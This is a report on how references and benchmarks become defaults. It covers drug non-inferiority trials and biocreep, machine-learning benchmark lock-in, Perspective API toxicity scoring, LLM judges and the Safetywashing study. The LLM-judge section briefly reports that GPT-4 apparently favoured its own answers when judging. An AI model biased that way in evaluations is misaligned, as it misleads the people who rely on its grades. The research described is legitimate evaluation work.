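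Non-inferiority trials also lack a built-in check against careless work, which can help the new drug pass by making the two drugs look alike. In a trial designed to show that one drug is better than another, careless work usually hides a difference and so counts against the new drug. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of passing a drug that is too weak can rise from 2.5% to as much as 10%. *Through the looking glass* reports that the European Medicines Agency recommends including a placebo group where possible, so that researchers can confirm that the active control worked in that trial. But a placebo group is often unethical in the cases that call for a non-inferiority trial.

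### The arithmetic of baseline drift

When each new drug becomes the active control for the next, small losses in effectiveness can accumulate. Statisticians call this biocreep. It is an example of baseline drift, in which accepted risk gradually rises when people compare each new system with the last one they accepted.

Suppose that the original drug has a cure rate of *e*, and each new drug's cure rate may be lower than the last one's by at most *m*. The first successor must then have a cure rate of at least *e* − *m*, the second at least *e* − 2*m*, and the *n*th at least *e* − *nm*. In the following example, the original drug A cures 80% of patients, a placebo would cure 50%, and the margin *m* is ten percentage points.

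| Trial | Cure rate of the active control | Lowest cure rate that the margin permits |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 80% | 70% |
| C against B | 70% | 60% |
| D against C | 60% | 50% |

After three approvals, the rule permits a drug that is no better than a placebo, although each trial allowed only a modest loss of effectiveness. If every trial had used A as the active control, D and any later drug would have needed to cure at least 70% of patients.

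A rule that preserves half of the effect slows the drift but does not stop it. If the first product prevents 95% of infections and each successor only just meets the rule, the second prevents 77.6%, the third 52.7% and the fourth 31.2%. The benefit never quite reaches zero, but by the fourth product two-thirds of it is gone.

When limits are set as ratios, the increases in risk they allow compound with each new comparison. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, found that comparisons of stents or heart valves from different manufacturers often allowed relative margins above 1.5. It warns of biocreep, a gradual worsening of outcomes, if each generation is compared only with the previous one. With a limit of 1.5, four successive generations could raise the rate of bad outcomes to about five times the original.

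These are the worst results the rules permit, much worse than a typical chain would be. The confidence interval must lie inside the margin, so a drug that is truly ten points worse has only a 2.5% chance of passing. Three such drugs in a row would each pass on their first attempt about once in 64,000 times. Drugs with smaller losses are more likely to pass. In a trial large enough to give an equally good drug a 90% chance of passing, a drug that is five points worse passes about 37% of the time. Three of them in a row would pass about 5% of the time and lower the cure rate from 80% to 65%.

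### How often drift happens

Members of the US Congress, worried about biocreep, asked GAO to investigate. GAO examined 175 new drug applications submitted between fiscal years 2002 and 2009. Of these, 43 included non-inferiority trials, and the FDA approved 18 of the 43 based mainly on those trials. Most of the margins ranged from 5% to 20%, and 10% was the most common.

GAO found no evidence of biocreep among the 18 drugs. Some of their active controls had been approved through comparison with another drug, which could begin a chain of such comparisons. But FDA officials said that later trials would most likely keep the original active control unless the newer drug had proved superior. In its review of one approved drug, the FDA also noted that the drug would be unsuitable as an active control.

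This is reassuring about the FDA's practice, but GAO acknowledged that such trials cannot settle the matter. Without a placebo group, they don't directly measure how much of the original effect remains. Twelve of the 18 applications included trials that measured a substitute for patients' health, such as blood sugar, and the experts GAO consulted said this increases uncertainty.

Trial results are similarly mixed. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, obtained results for 63 of 74 completed trials registered between 2000 and 2007. The new treatments did slightly better than the old ones on average. Beryl and Vach therefore concluded that biocreep was not imminent on average, but they still saw a risk that individual trials would lead to the approval of inferior treatments.

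Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, estimated that risk from the margins and sample sizes of 174 trials. They simulated each trial 10,000 times and counted how often a treatment that passed was worse than the active control. The median was 56%, assuming that 69% of treatments are worse when they enter a trial. If only half are worse, the average falls to 36%. The positive results in the earlier study suggest that this second assumption may be closer to the truth. Many of the inferior treatments would also be only slightly inferior, so the simulations support concern about wide margins more than they show that medicine is getting worse.

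Drift is easier to study in simulated software updates, because researchers know exactly how good each version is. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated a program that diagnoses a disease. They judged it by its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if it improved one measure and worsened the other by no more than five percentage points.

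In one simulation by Feng and colleagues, each update made one of two measures 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating which one got worse. Each pair of updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points, even though each update looked like a reasonable trade on its own. Twenty updates would lower each measure by 12.5 points. When updates were compared only with the last approved version, the program consistently got worse. Requiring each update to be acceptable against every earlier approved version kept the decline under control.

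Always comparing updates with the original version had a different drawback. In a second simulation, the proposed updates improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. By then even poor updates beat the original version, so this policy performed about as badly as approving everything. Comparing only with the latest version gave the best average performance here, because it approved improvements more readily than the stricter policies. An old reference can therefore prevent drift below the original standard but still let a regulator lose most of the progress made since.

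### How the three regimes differ

| | Medical devices under 510(k) | Railways under Regulation 402/2013 | Drugs in non-inferiority trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reference | The manufacturer, subject to FDA review | The proposer, subject to independent assessment | The manufacturer, subject to FDA review |
| Whether an approved product can become the next reference | Yes, as soon as the FDA clears it | Yes, once experience has shown it to be safe | Yes, but the FDA tends to keep the original |
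| Whether an old reference must meet current rules | Generally no | Yes | It needs good evidence of effectiveness, but not always FDA approval |
| How much worse a new product may be | No fixed margin; it must be "as safe and effective" | No worse | Up to the margin |

In all three regimes, the company that wants approval proposes the reference, much as AI companies do when their policies let them compare their models with competitors' models. Companies therefore have a reason to pick a reference that is easy to match. To counter this, the FDA's guidance on drugs recommends using the most effective available drug as the active control. Regulators can also refuse the comparison. The FDA had approved drugs for sinusitis and some other mild infections based on non-inferiority trials, but in 2007 and 2008 it advised that such trials might not be able to show that a drug works against these infections,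 because it could find no existing drug with a consistent effect.

The railway rules ban any loss, so permitted losses can't add up along a chain of comparisons. Undetected losses are still possible in both railways and devices, because a company can mistake a slightly worse product for an equal one. Occasionally checking a chain against something outside it therefore makes it safer. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends setting margins partly from the original placebo trials of the active control. The railway rules provide a similar check by requiring that a reference still qualify for approval, so a system that regulators would now reject can't justify a new one.

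That rule would have been hard to apply to the American devices of 1976, for which no earlier approval existed. The railway requirement for a record in use could be just as hard to meet for a technology that changes quickly. The EU's Code of Practice has the same problem with its "safe reference models", since developers may replace an AI model before it has been in use long enough to show how safe it is.

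## How machine-learning benchmarks became defaults, 2009 to 2022

Machine-learning benchmarks became standard through the habits of the researchers who published results and reviewed one another's papers. Nobody in the field had the power that regulators have to refuse the reference a drug company or a railway proposes. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) traces benchmarking to government funders, who introduced it after the "AI winter" of the 1980s, a slump in support for AI, to see what their grants were achieving. Researchers have since come to treat a good score on a well-known benchmark as the usual proof that a new method works.

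### From dataset to default

A benchmark usually starts as a dataset published with a task and a scoring method. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes how benchmarks tend to gain users. The creators often set up a leaderboard, a public ranking of submitted models, which attracts more entries, and early citations make later ones more likely. Some benchmarks fade because they are awkward to use or because the subject already has plenty of tests. Others become popular when an influential paper happens to use them. For example, one test of whether models can match verbs to their subjects became more popular after researchers used it to show that older networks had an advantage over Transformers, the design behind most current language models.

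Using a popular benchmark also saves work. A researcher who tests a new model on it can copy other models' scores from earlier papers. On an unfamiliar test, they would have to run all those models themselves. Koch and colleagues add that standard benchmarks often come with software that makes them easy to run. Researchers also reuse the code and settings of earlier successful models, which suit the old test and may not suit a new one.

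Reviewers then make the habit harder to break. According to Dehghani and colleagues, every machine-learning researcher will eventually receive a review complaining that they left out a particular dataset or failed to beat the best score on it. No written rule requires the usual benchmark, but researchers learn to choose it to avoid such complaints. Some conference organisers have resisted this. In 2020, a conference on language processing told reviewers not to reject a paper just because its method had not achieved the best score.

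ImageNet, a photograph collection from 2009, became the default benchmark for image recognition. Work on classifying images intensified from 2013, earlier than work on most other tasks, because it was one of the first areas where neural networks excelled, according to *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022). ImageNet's creators designed it for recognising and locating objects, but researchers now also regularly use it to test programs that generate images. Others have built variants, such as ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A, to test whether models cope with unusual pictures. Researchers kept relying on the original although about 6% of the labels in its validation set are wrong. Dehghani and colleagues cite work showing that correcting such errors can change the ranking of models with similar scores.

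GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), released in 2018, had an easier start because it combined datasets that researchers already knew. *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* presents choosing standard tasks as a way to win the community's acceptance. Dehghani and colleagues checked every paper with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and all of them used GLUE. This shows how standard GLUE had become, but not that using it helped those papers succeed, because Dehghani and colleagues did not check how many little-cited papers also used it.

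### How concentrated the field became

Koch and colleagues measured how far researchers had settled on the same datasets. They used Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine-learning papers and results, and grouped the papers by task, such as face recognition or sentiment analysis. This analysis covered 133 tasks, 2,063 datasets and 26,691 papers.

For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists often use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. The coefficient is the average difference in use between two datasets, divided by twice the average use. Suppose a task has four datasets, used 13, 3, 3 and 1 times. The six pairs differ by six uses on average, and the average dataset has five uses, so the coefficient is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6.

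The median task in 2020 had the same coefficient. After adjusting for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimated that coefficients had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The trend was weaker in language processing, where its direction depended on the statistical model. Across all tasks, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

The origin of a dataset can matter to people outside the field. Four of the eight most-used face recognition datasets were funded only by companies, the US military or the Chinese government, and these four made up about a third of uses. One of them was MS-Celeb-1M, which its creators withdrew after a privacy controversy.

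Such figures alone do not show lock-in. Koch and colleagues note that researchers must concentrate on a benchmark for a while to learn whether it is good. Large datasets are also expensive to collect and label, and few institutions have access to material such as medical records or the logs of self-driving cars. If those institutions made the best datasets and everyone chose the best, use would be just as concentrated even without lock-in.

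To find traits that popular datasets share, Ott and colleagues compared 20 of the most used datasets with 20 of the least used, all with first results in 2018.

| | Popular datasets | Unpopular datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of papers with results | 14 | 2 |
| Median number of task types | 2 | 1 |
| Had a leaderboard of their own | 35% | 0% |
| First or last author from a leading company or university | 50% | 20% |
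| Began as part of a competition | 10% | 15% |

Apart from the small gap in the last row, these differences are too large for chance to explain easily, but most of them can be explained in two ways. A leaderboard attracts entries, but it can also be a sign that the creators made their dataset carefully. Famous institutions may produce more useful datasets, or other researchers may notice their datasets more. Versatility could also be partly a result of popularity, because the count of task types includes uses that the creators never planned, and a dataset may collect more of those once it is popular.

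### Different tasks, different winners

The choice of benchmark matters partly because reasonable tests can rank models in different orders. Dehghani and colleagues showed this with SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks that Alex Wang and colleagues published in 2019 as the successor to their GLUE benchmark. They took the scores of more than 55 models and recalculated the averages for different selections of tasks. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners. When they compared the top three or the top five models, almost 60 of the 70 rankings disagreed.

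Rankings of 32 image models also differed across the 19 tasks of one benchmark. Rankings on a single task had an average correlation of about 0.6 with the overall ranking, which on the measure used means that about four in five pairs of models were in the same order in both. On some tasks the correlation was negative, so models that did well on them tended to do worse overall.

Many of the language models were variants of one design, and some may have scored so closely that small differences could easily reorder them. Any benchmark must include some tasks and leave out others, so the disagreement is not a sign of lock-in. But a field that settles on one benchmark also chooses, perhaps without discussing it, which methods will look best.

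This is a greater problem when people treat a score as a measure of general ability. GLUE's name suggests that it tests language understanding as a whole, but Dehghani and colleagues count seven of its eight tasks that require a model to relate two or more pieces of text, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Transformers have an advantage on these tasks because they can process the texts together. If GLUE had used a different and equally practical set of tasks, researchers might have put more effort into other designs. This is an example of the feedback loop that Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li describe between benchmarks and types of model.

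Any dataset is a limited collection of examples that particular people gathered in particular circumstances, so someone has to check whether a high score on it predicts how well a model will do elsewhere. For example, SNLI was long the standard test of whether a model could tell if one sentence follows from another. Researchers later discovered that a model could often get the right answer after reading only one of the two sentences, so a high score was weak evidence that the model could reason about how they were related. By then, according to Dehghani and colleagues, people in that area regarded SNLI as practically compulsory.

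### How many benchmarks catch on, and how many wear out

Most published tests never become defaults. Ott and colleagues collected 3,765 image and language benchmarks, also from Papers With Code, and found that only 1,935 (51%) had results from at least three different dates. They estimated from a sample of 365 papers that the catalogue contained only about a third of the results that had set a new record, so some of the neglected benchmarks probably had more users than the data suggest.

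A benchmark can also stop being useful after it succeeds. Saturation is the point at which the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. Ott and colleagues had enough data on 654 benchmarks to plot how the best score changed over time. Some benchmarks have more than one metric, so there were 1,079 curves, which they sorted by shape:

- 43% showed fairly steady growth.
- 35% rose early and then levelled off.
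- 22% stayed flat for a long time before a sudden jump.

A curve may level off because the benchmark is saturated, but also because researchers ran out of ideas or lost interest, so the 35% is not an estimate of how many benchmarks had saturated. It also covers only the minority of benchmarks that researchers used often enough to produce a curve.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examines 60 commercially important language-model benchmarks, taken from major developers' technical reports, and finds that nearly half had saturated, with higher rates among older ones. Expert-curated benchmarks were less prone to saturation, but keeping the test data private made no clear difference.

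Researchers have a reason to leave an established benchmark once it is saturated, because a developer can't use it to show that a new model is better when all the leading models get nearly the same score. Lock-in should therefore be weaker for tests of ability than for a keyboard layout, which keeps working however many people have learned it.

### What a Gini coefficient of 0.889 measures

*Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) counts how many of the 248 language-model benchmarks in a registry from the company Evidently AI came from each country. The United States, China and the United Kingdom together produced 83% of them, and the Gini coefficient across countries was 0.889. That is much higher than the coefficient Koch and colleagues reported, but the two coefficients measure different things.

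This shows that a few countries make most of the benchmarks in that registry. It doesn't measure how often people use them, so it can't show whose tests have become defaults or whether users would like to stop using them. It also can't be compared with the 0.60 for the median task, because that figure describes the use of datasets, not their origin. The data are also rough, because Cebrian and colleagues had a language model infer each author's institution and country, and they acknowledge that their criteria favour well-documented projects in English.

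They contrast the concentration of benchmarks with the spread of model-making to new companies and countries. But models look about as concentrated by country as benchmarks do. In their own counts, the same three countries account for about 87% of the models whose developer has a known headquarters.

A second coefficient, of about 0.89, bears more directly on who sets the defaults. Cebrian and colleagues scored each benchmark by its citations and the number of programmers who had bookmarked its code, then divided the score among the institutions behind it. The top institution held about 31% of the total, and the top three held nearly half. But the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. Its checks of the result start from a coefficient of 0.675, not 0.89, and it gives 0.042 as the sum of the institutions' squared shares, although a 31% share alone would contribute 0.096. Adjusting for the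 benchmarks' age lowers the coefficient by up to 14%, partly because older ones have had longer to collect citations.

Cebrian and colleagues also simulated how concentration arises, in a model that resembles Arthur's. Evaluators arrive one at a time and usually pick a popular benchmark, though they avoid overused ones to some extent. Occasionally an evaluator publishes a new benchmark instead. With almost no new benchmarks, a single benchmark took over, however strongly evaluators avoided overuse. Once about one in 10,000 evaluators published a new one, concentration collapsed.

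That threshold is surprisingly low. Each simulation had 10,000 arrivals, so it would have produced about one new benchmark, which could hardly break up a monopoly. The registry also offers little support for the result. Researchers published far more benchmarks after 2021, but Cebrian and colleagues could not distinguish the change in concentration from zero.

### What a common test is worth

Concentration has benefits that critics of any particular benchmark have to weigh. Koch and colleagues say that shared datasets make it easier to enter the field, because a wealthy institution pays to collect and label the data and everyone else can use them. Researchers can also agree quickly on whether a new method is an improvement, without waiting for slower debates about theory. Koch and colleagues credit these advantages with helping to make machine learning a field of unusually rapid discovery.

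Without a common test, researchers can struggle to establish which method is best. Dehghani and colleagues give the example of recommender systems, which suggest films or products. Researchers often use the same public film ratings, but they divide them differently into training and test sets and score the results with different metrics. In one case, changing the metric reversed the ranking of two methods. As a result, it is still unclear which modern method is best, and researchers can choose a set-up that makes their own look better.

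Results on a shared dataset are hard to compare if people use it in different ways. Hundreds of papers have tested learning programs on a collection of old Atari video games, but some used 49 games and others 57, and some ended a round when the player lost a life, others when the game was over. Dehghani and colleagues cite research that partly blames weak comparisons for a decade of stagnation in work on search engines in the early 2000s.

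When thousands of researchers adjust their models to the same test, its scores can in theory become almost meaningless. Researchers who built fresh test sets for some popular datasets found less of this problem than theory had predicted, and a study of machine-learning competitions found no significant sign of it. Dehghani and colleagues also cite a 2021 paper by Arora and Zhang, who find studies with fresh test sets somewhat reassuring but point out that researchers can't always build one, especially for rare or one-time events.

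Any reasonable test that everyone used would bring nearly all of these benefits. They are good reasons to have a default and to be careful about changing it, but they don't show that ImageNet or GLUE was the right one.

### Lock-in or merit

If researchers chose benchmarks only for their quality, they would mostly use ones that suit their task. Koch and colleagues compared how often researchers borrow datasets from other tasks with how many they make for their own. The table gives the figures for the median task.

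| Field | Uses that involve a borrowed dataset | Datasets in use that researchers made for the task |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| General methods | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language processing | 27.4% | 76.0% |

Researchers working on a typical task had made most of its datasets themselves but tended to use datasets borrowed from other tasks more often. In image generation, an extreme case, only about 7.5% of papers used a dataset designed for generating images. Merit is a weaker explanation for this borrowing than for concentration on a few datasets, because a dataset made for the task should usually fit it better. Language processing looks much less locked in by this measure, even though it had GLUE.

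Borrowing a dataset can still be sensible, because a large, carefully labelled collection of photographs may test image generation better than a small one made for the purpose. Some researchers also add new labels to a borrowed dataset, and the figures don't distinguish this from using it unchanged. Koch and colleagues therefore decline to call high rates of borrowing bad.

Reviewers' behaviour is more direct evidence. A reviewer who asks for a benchmark because everybody uses it, without considering whether it suits the paper, rewards the author for following others, which is the increasing return that Arthur's model depends on. However, Dehghani and colleagues describe such requests from experience and did not count them. None of these studies asked researchers which benchmark they would have used if earlier results and reviewers' expectations had not mattered.

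Choosing on merit is also limited to the tests that exist. Ott and colleagues describe an earlier study in which they compared the tasks doctors wanted AI to take over with the available medical benchmarks. Doctors most urgently wanted help with documentation and administrative work, but there were no benchmarks for either. Ott and colleagues advise benchmark creators to start from such needs instead of from easily obtained data.

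Eriksson and colleagues found many more complaints in a review of about 100 critical studies from 2014 to 2024, over half of them from 2023 or later. These studies repeatedly found weaknesses in benchmarks that the field regarded as the best available. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that cultural, commercial and competitive pressures shape benchmarking and often put record scores ahead of wider social concerns. This fits path dependence better than a contest on quality alone. But they found the studies by following citations from well-known critiques, so the review can't show what share of benchmarks are poor. Liebowitz and Margolis would also ask whether a better test was available and worth the expense, which evidence of flaws can't establish.

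Researchers have replaced some defaults. They introduced Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, because they thought the older MNIST collection of handwritten digits was overused and too easy. They also moved from SNLI to the broader MultiNLI, and from GLUE to SuperGLUE. These changes are evidence against the strongest form of lock-in, in which nobody can leave a default. But a successor often comes from the same creators or keeps much of the old format, so a field can abandon a test and still keep most of the assumptions behind it. SuperGLUE, for example, kept GLUE's practice of averaging scores over a set of language tasks.

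## How safety research inherited its models and tests, 2020 to 2024

Much of the early research on the safety of language models relied on Perspective API, a tool that newspapers used to moderate readers' comments. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017. Researchers send it a short text and receive a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

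### A comment filter becomes a safety test

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used Perspective to test language models. They collected sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and used Perspective's scores to pick 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They cut each of the 100,000 sentences in half. A language model receives the first half, called the prompt, and continues it 25 times. Perspective scores each continuation, and those scoring above 0.5 count as toxic.

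The test has two metrics. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts that lead to at least one toxic continuation. If the highest scores for three prompts are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the expected maximum toxicity is 0.6 and the toxicity probability is two-thirds.

Gehman and colleagues tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-3. Even when the prompt was not toxic, the toxicity probability, meaning the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, ranged from 44% to 60%. A user would typically see toxic text less often than that, because the measure counts 25 continuations per prompt. For example, if each continuation had an independent 2.7% chance of being toxic, about half the prompts would produce at least one toxic continuation.

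Gehman and colleagues chose an automatic tool because they also wanted to score at least 80 gigabytes of web text, far more than people could read. On small samples, their own classifications matched Perspective's for 88% of web documents but only 80% of texts written by a model. They also warned that such tools overestimate toxicity in African American English and in sentences that mention minorities, such as "I'm a gay man". Researchers who adopted the test could therefore know about its main weaknesses from the start.

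### Why other researchers adopted it

Later papers often used Perspective because earlier ones had. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, kept Perspective's definition of toxicity partly to compare their results directly with previous work. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google language model, pairs RealToxicityPrompts with Perspective "like the previous studies". In 2022, HELM, a large collection of tests from Stanford University, included a shorter version of this test, with 1,000 prompts and five continuations of each. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, describe the combination of RealToxicityPrompts and Perspective as the accepted standard for classifying toxicity, despite its known limitations.

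*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 29 to filter training text, and 50 to study online discussion. Another 83 tested the tool, and 18 were general critiques.

Perspective was free, fast, easy to use and backed by Google's reputation. Jigsaw also documented it better than most companies document commercial tools. Once HELM and other test collections included it, each new result gave the next researcher another reason to use it, as in Arthur's model of adoption. Hartmann and colleagues call this path dependence, but acknowledge that their evidence is qualitative.

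Researchers also chose Perspective partly on merit. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which Perspective detected hate speech in realistic conditions better than academic models did, but still performed poorly. This comparison suggests that researchers had no better tool ready, although they could perhaps have built one. Relying on Perspective may therefore not have been an error by Liebowitz and Margolis's standard.

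### What a toxicity score measures

Researchers disagree about how to read Perspective's scores. Gehman and colleagues treat a score as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw had calibrated it. Hartmann and colleagues call the scores uncalibrated, because Jigsaw adjusted them to a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. The positions are close, because scores calibrated on one dataset can be misleading on another. A score of 0.7 may indicate a 70% chance of toxicity in Jigsaw's dataset, but it would then indicate only about an 11% chance in an otherwise similar collection where 5% of texts are toxic.

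Jigsaw tells users that a toxic comment is both rude and likely to drive people away, but its instructions let the people who labelled the training data mark a comment as toxic for either reason. Perspective also scores each text without information about who wrote it or to whom, so it can't distinguish an insult from a friendly use of the same word. Its performance also varies between languages. One abusive word scored 0.10 in Hindi, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

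Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether people would find a model less toxic when its toxicity scores fell. They removed toxic documents from a model's training data, steered its word choices and filtered its answers. Together these measures cut the toxicity probability after non-toxic prompts from 44% to 1%. Human raters also found the model less toxic overall.

After the strongest measures to reduce toxicity, raters judged most of the continuations with high Perspective scores to be harmless. In the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% of continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". False alarms make up a larger share of high scores as real toxicity becomes rarer. Perspective could therefore distinguish a very abusive model from a fairly clean one, but it was much less useful for comparing two fairly clean models.

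Using Perspective to both filter training data and score models can also hide its mistakes. Google and DeepMind have used it as a filter. If it wrongly flags a dialect as toxic, the filter removes texts in that dialect, and a model trained on the remaining texts will seldom write in it. When Perspective then scores the model's output, the model gets a lower toxicity score because it rarely uses the dialect.

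### When the measuring tool changes or disappears

A fixed set of prompts gives comparable results only if the scoring also stays fixed. Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time and told users that it could not announce every change. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) by scoring the original prompts again in February 2023. The number of prompts scored as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%).

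Being able to copy an earlier model's score is one of the main conveniences of a popular benchmark, but changes to Perspective make this risky. The newer version usually gave lower scores, so a researcher who tested a new method on it and compared the results with copied older ones could make the method look better than it was. One method published in 2022 had an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%, but Pozzobon and colleagues got 23.6% when they rescored the same texts a few months later.

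Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the answers of all 37 models in HELM, which was less than six months old. Scores on its main toxicity metric changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place when its share of toxic answers fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The least toxic models barely moved, so the problem mainly affected models with similar scores in the middle and lower parts of the ranking. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a control set of texts, scoring it again whenever a new model is added, and rescoring every older model if the control scores have changed.

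That remedy will soon be unavailable for Perspective. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will remain active until 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. It cites the progress of AI and lower demand for a separate toxicity tool. Published scores will remain after the closure, but nobody will be able to check them or score a new model's answers with the same tool.

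Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million short texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can run a new classifier on those texts and compare its scores with Perspective's. The comparison could help them interpret past results, but they can only use it to estimate the score Perspective would have given a new text.

Possible replacements share some of Perspective's problems. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw published for competitions, so it inherited much of Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's free moderation service uses the same name for whichever model is latest, so the model behind that name can change. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let users write their own definition of harmful text, but two laboratories that write different definitions will again get scores they can't compare.

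### GPT-4 as judge and opponent

Perspective doesn't measure whether an answer is helpful or follows instructions, so researchers began using language models to compare answers, and in 2023 GPT-4 became a common choice. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4's judgments matched people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Using GPT-4 was also much cheaper and faster than hiring people.

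Such comparisons often produce a win rate against a fixed opponent. Testers give the new model and the opponent the same prompts and ask the judge which answer is better. The win rate is the number of wins plus half the ties, divided by the number of comparisons. If a new model wins 90 of 200 comparisons and ties 10, its win rate is (90 + 5) ÷ 200, or 47.5%. Against a weaker opponent, the same answers might win 80% of the time.

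AlpacaEval, a Stanford test of 805 instructions, originally compared each model's answers with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Leading models came to win more than 90% of these comparisons, so the test was nearly saturated. The second version used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo both to write the answers for comparison and to judge which answers were better.

Zheng and colleagues measured several biases in model judges. When they swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, and otherwise it usually favoured the first answer. Testers can correct for this by asking for a verdict in both orders and recording a tie if the two disagree. GPT-4 also appeared to favour its own answers, giving them a win rate about ten percentage points higher than human judges did, but the researchers had too little data to be sure that this was a real bias.

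The length of a model's answers also affects its score. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that when GPT-4 Turbo was asked for shorter or longer answers, their win rate against its normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. The paper introduced a statistical correction for length, which made AlpacaEval's ranking more similar to one built from users' votes.

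A provider disrupts a test less by withdrawing the opponent model than by withdrawing the judge. OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003 in January 2024, but testers can still use its saved answers to the 805 instructions, although they can't get its answers to new questions. A judge has to read every new model's answers, so if it is withdrawn, testers must choose another judge and grade all the earlier answers again to continue the series. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open-weight models with clear version numbers for new projects, and say that anyone who uses a model to judge toxicity should publish the model's instructions and settings.

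Researchers continue to use commercial models as judges. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026), which tests whether models can keep to a requested perspective, uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade models including Google's own Gemma 3. This creates the kind of conflict of interest that AILuminate's panel of judges is meant to reduce, though it does not show that the grades favour Gemma.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

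The number of safety tests grew quickly in this period. Eriksson and colleagues cite a survey in which about 46% of the relevant safety benchmarks dated from 2023. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether such tests measured safety or only a model's general ability. They define "safetywashing" as presenting general improvements in ability as progress on safety.

The method has three steps:

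1. Collect models' scores on 12 ability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them on the same scale.
2. Find the weighted combination of these tests that captures the most variation between models. This is called the first principal component, and each model's value on it is its capabilities score. For the 26 chat models in the study, it captured about 71% of the variation.
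3. Rank the models by capabilities score and by each safety test, then calculate how closely the two rankings agree.

The last step uses Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if they are reversed. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on ability and 1, 3, 2, 4 on safety, the correlation is 0.8. The table gives some results for chat models. Higher scores always mean safer behaviour.

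| Test | What it measures | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
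| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Pairs of ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68, so ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench followed general ability at least as closely as a typical ability test did. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to ability and to the amount of computing used in training. Older tests of resistance to deliberate misuse mostly had high correlations with ability, while newer ones had slightly negative correlations.

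The choice of default test can therefore reverse a safety rating. A standard that used TruthfulQA would tend to rate more capable models as safer, while one that used WMDP would tend to rate them as more dangerous. Both ratings could be accurate for the risk each test measures.

A high correlation doesn't make a test wrong. More capable models may really repeat fewer misconceptions, which would benefit users. Ren and colleagues accept that some safety problems shrink as models improve, and argue that safety researchers should concentrate on the problems that remain. They also say that a low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good. Their threshold for a low correlation, 0.4, is rough, because with only 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.7.

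*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presented the work on the forum LessWrong, where commenters raised another problem. A user called nostalgebraist asked what the paper meant by the "slope" of a benchmark, which it mentions alongside correlation but does not explain in its methods. The distinction matters because correlation ignores the size of an improvement. If every model scores between 95% and 96%, their ranking could match their ability perfectly, but a developer would have little progress to advertise. A co-author replied that they had used correlations mainly to have a standard measure across tests.

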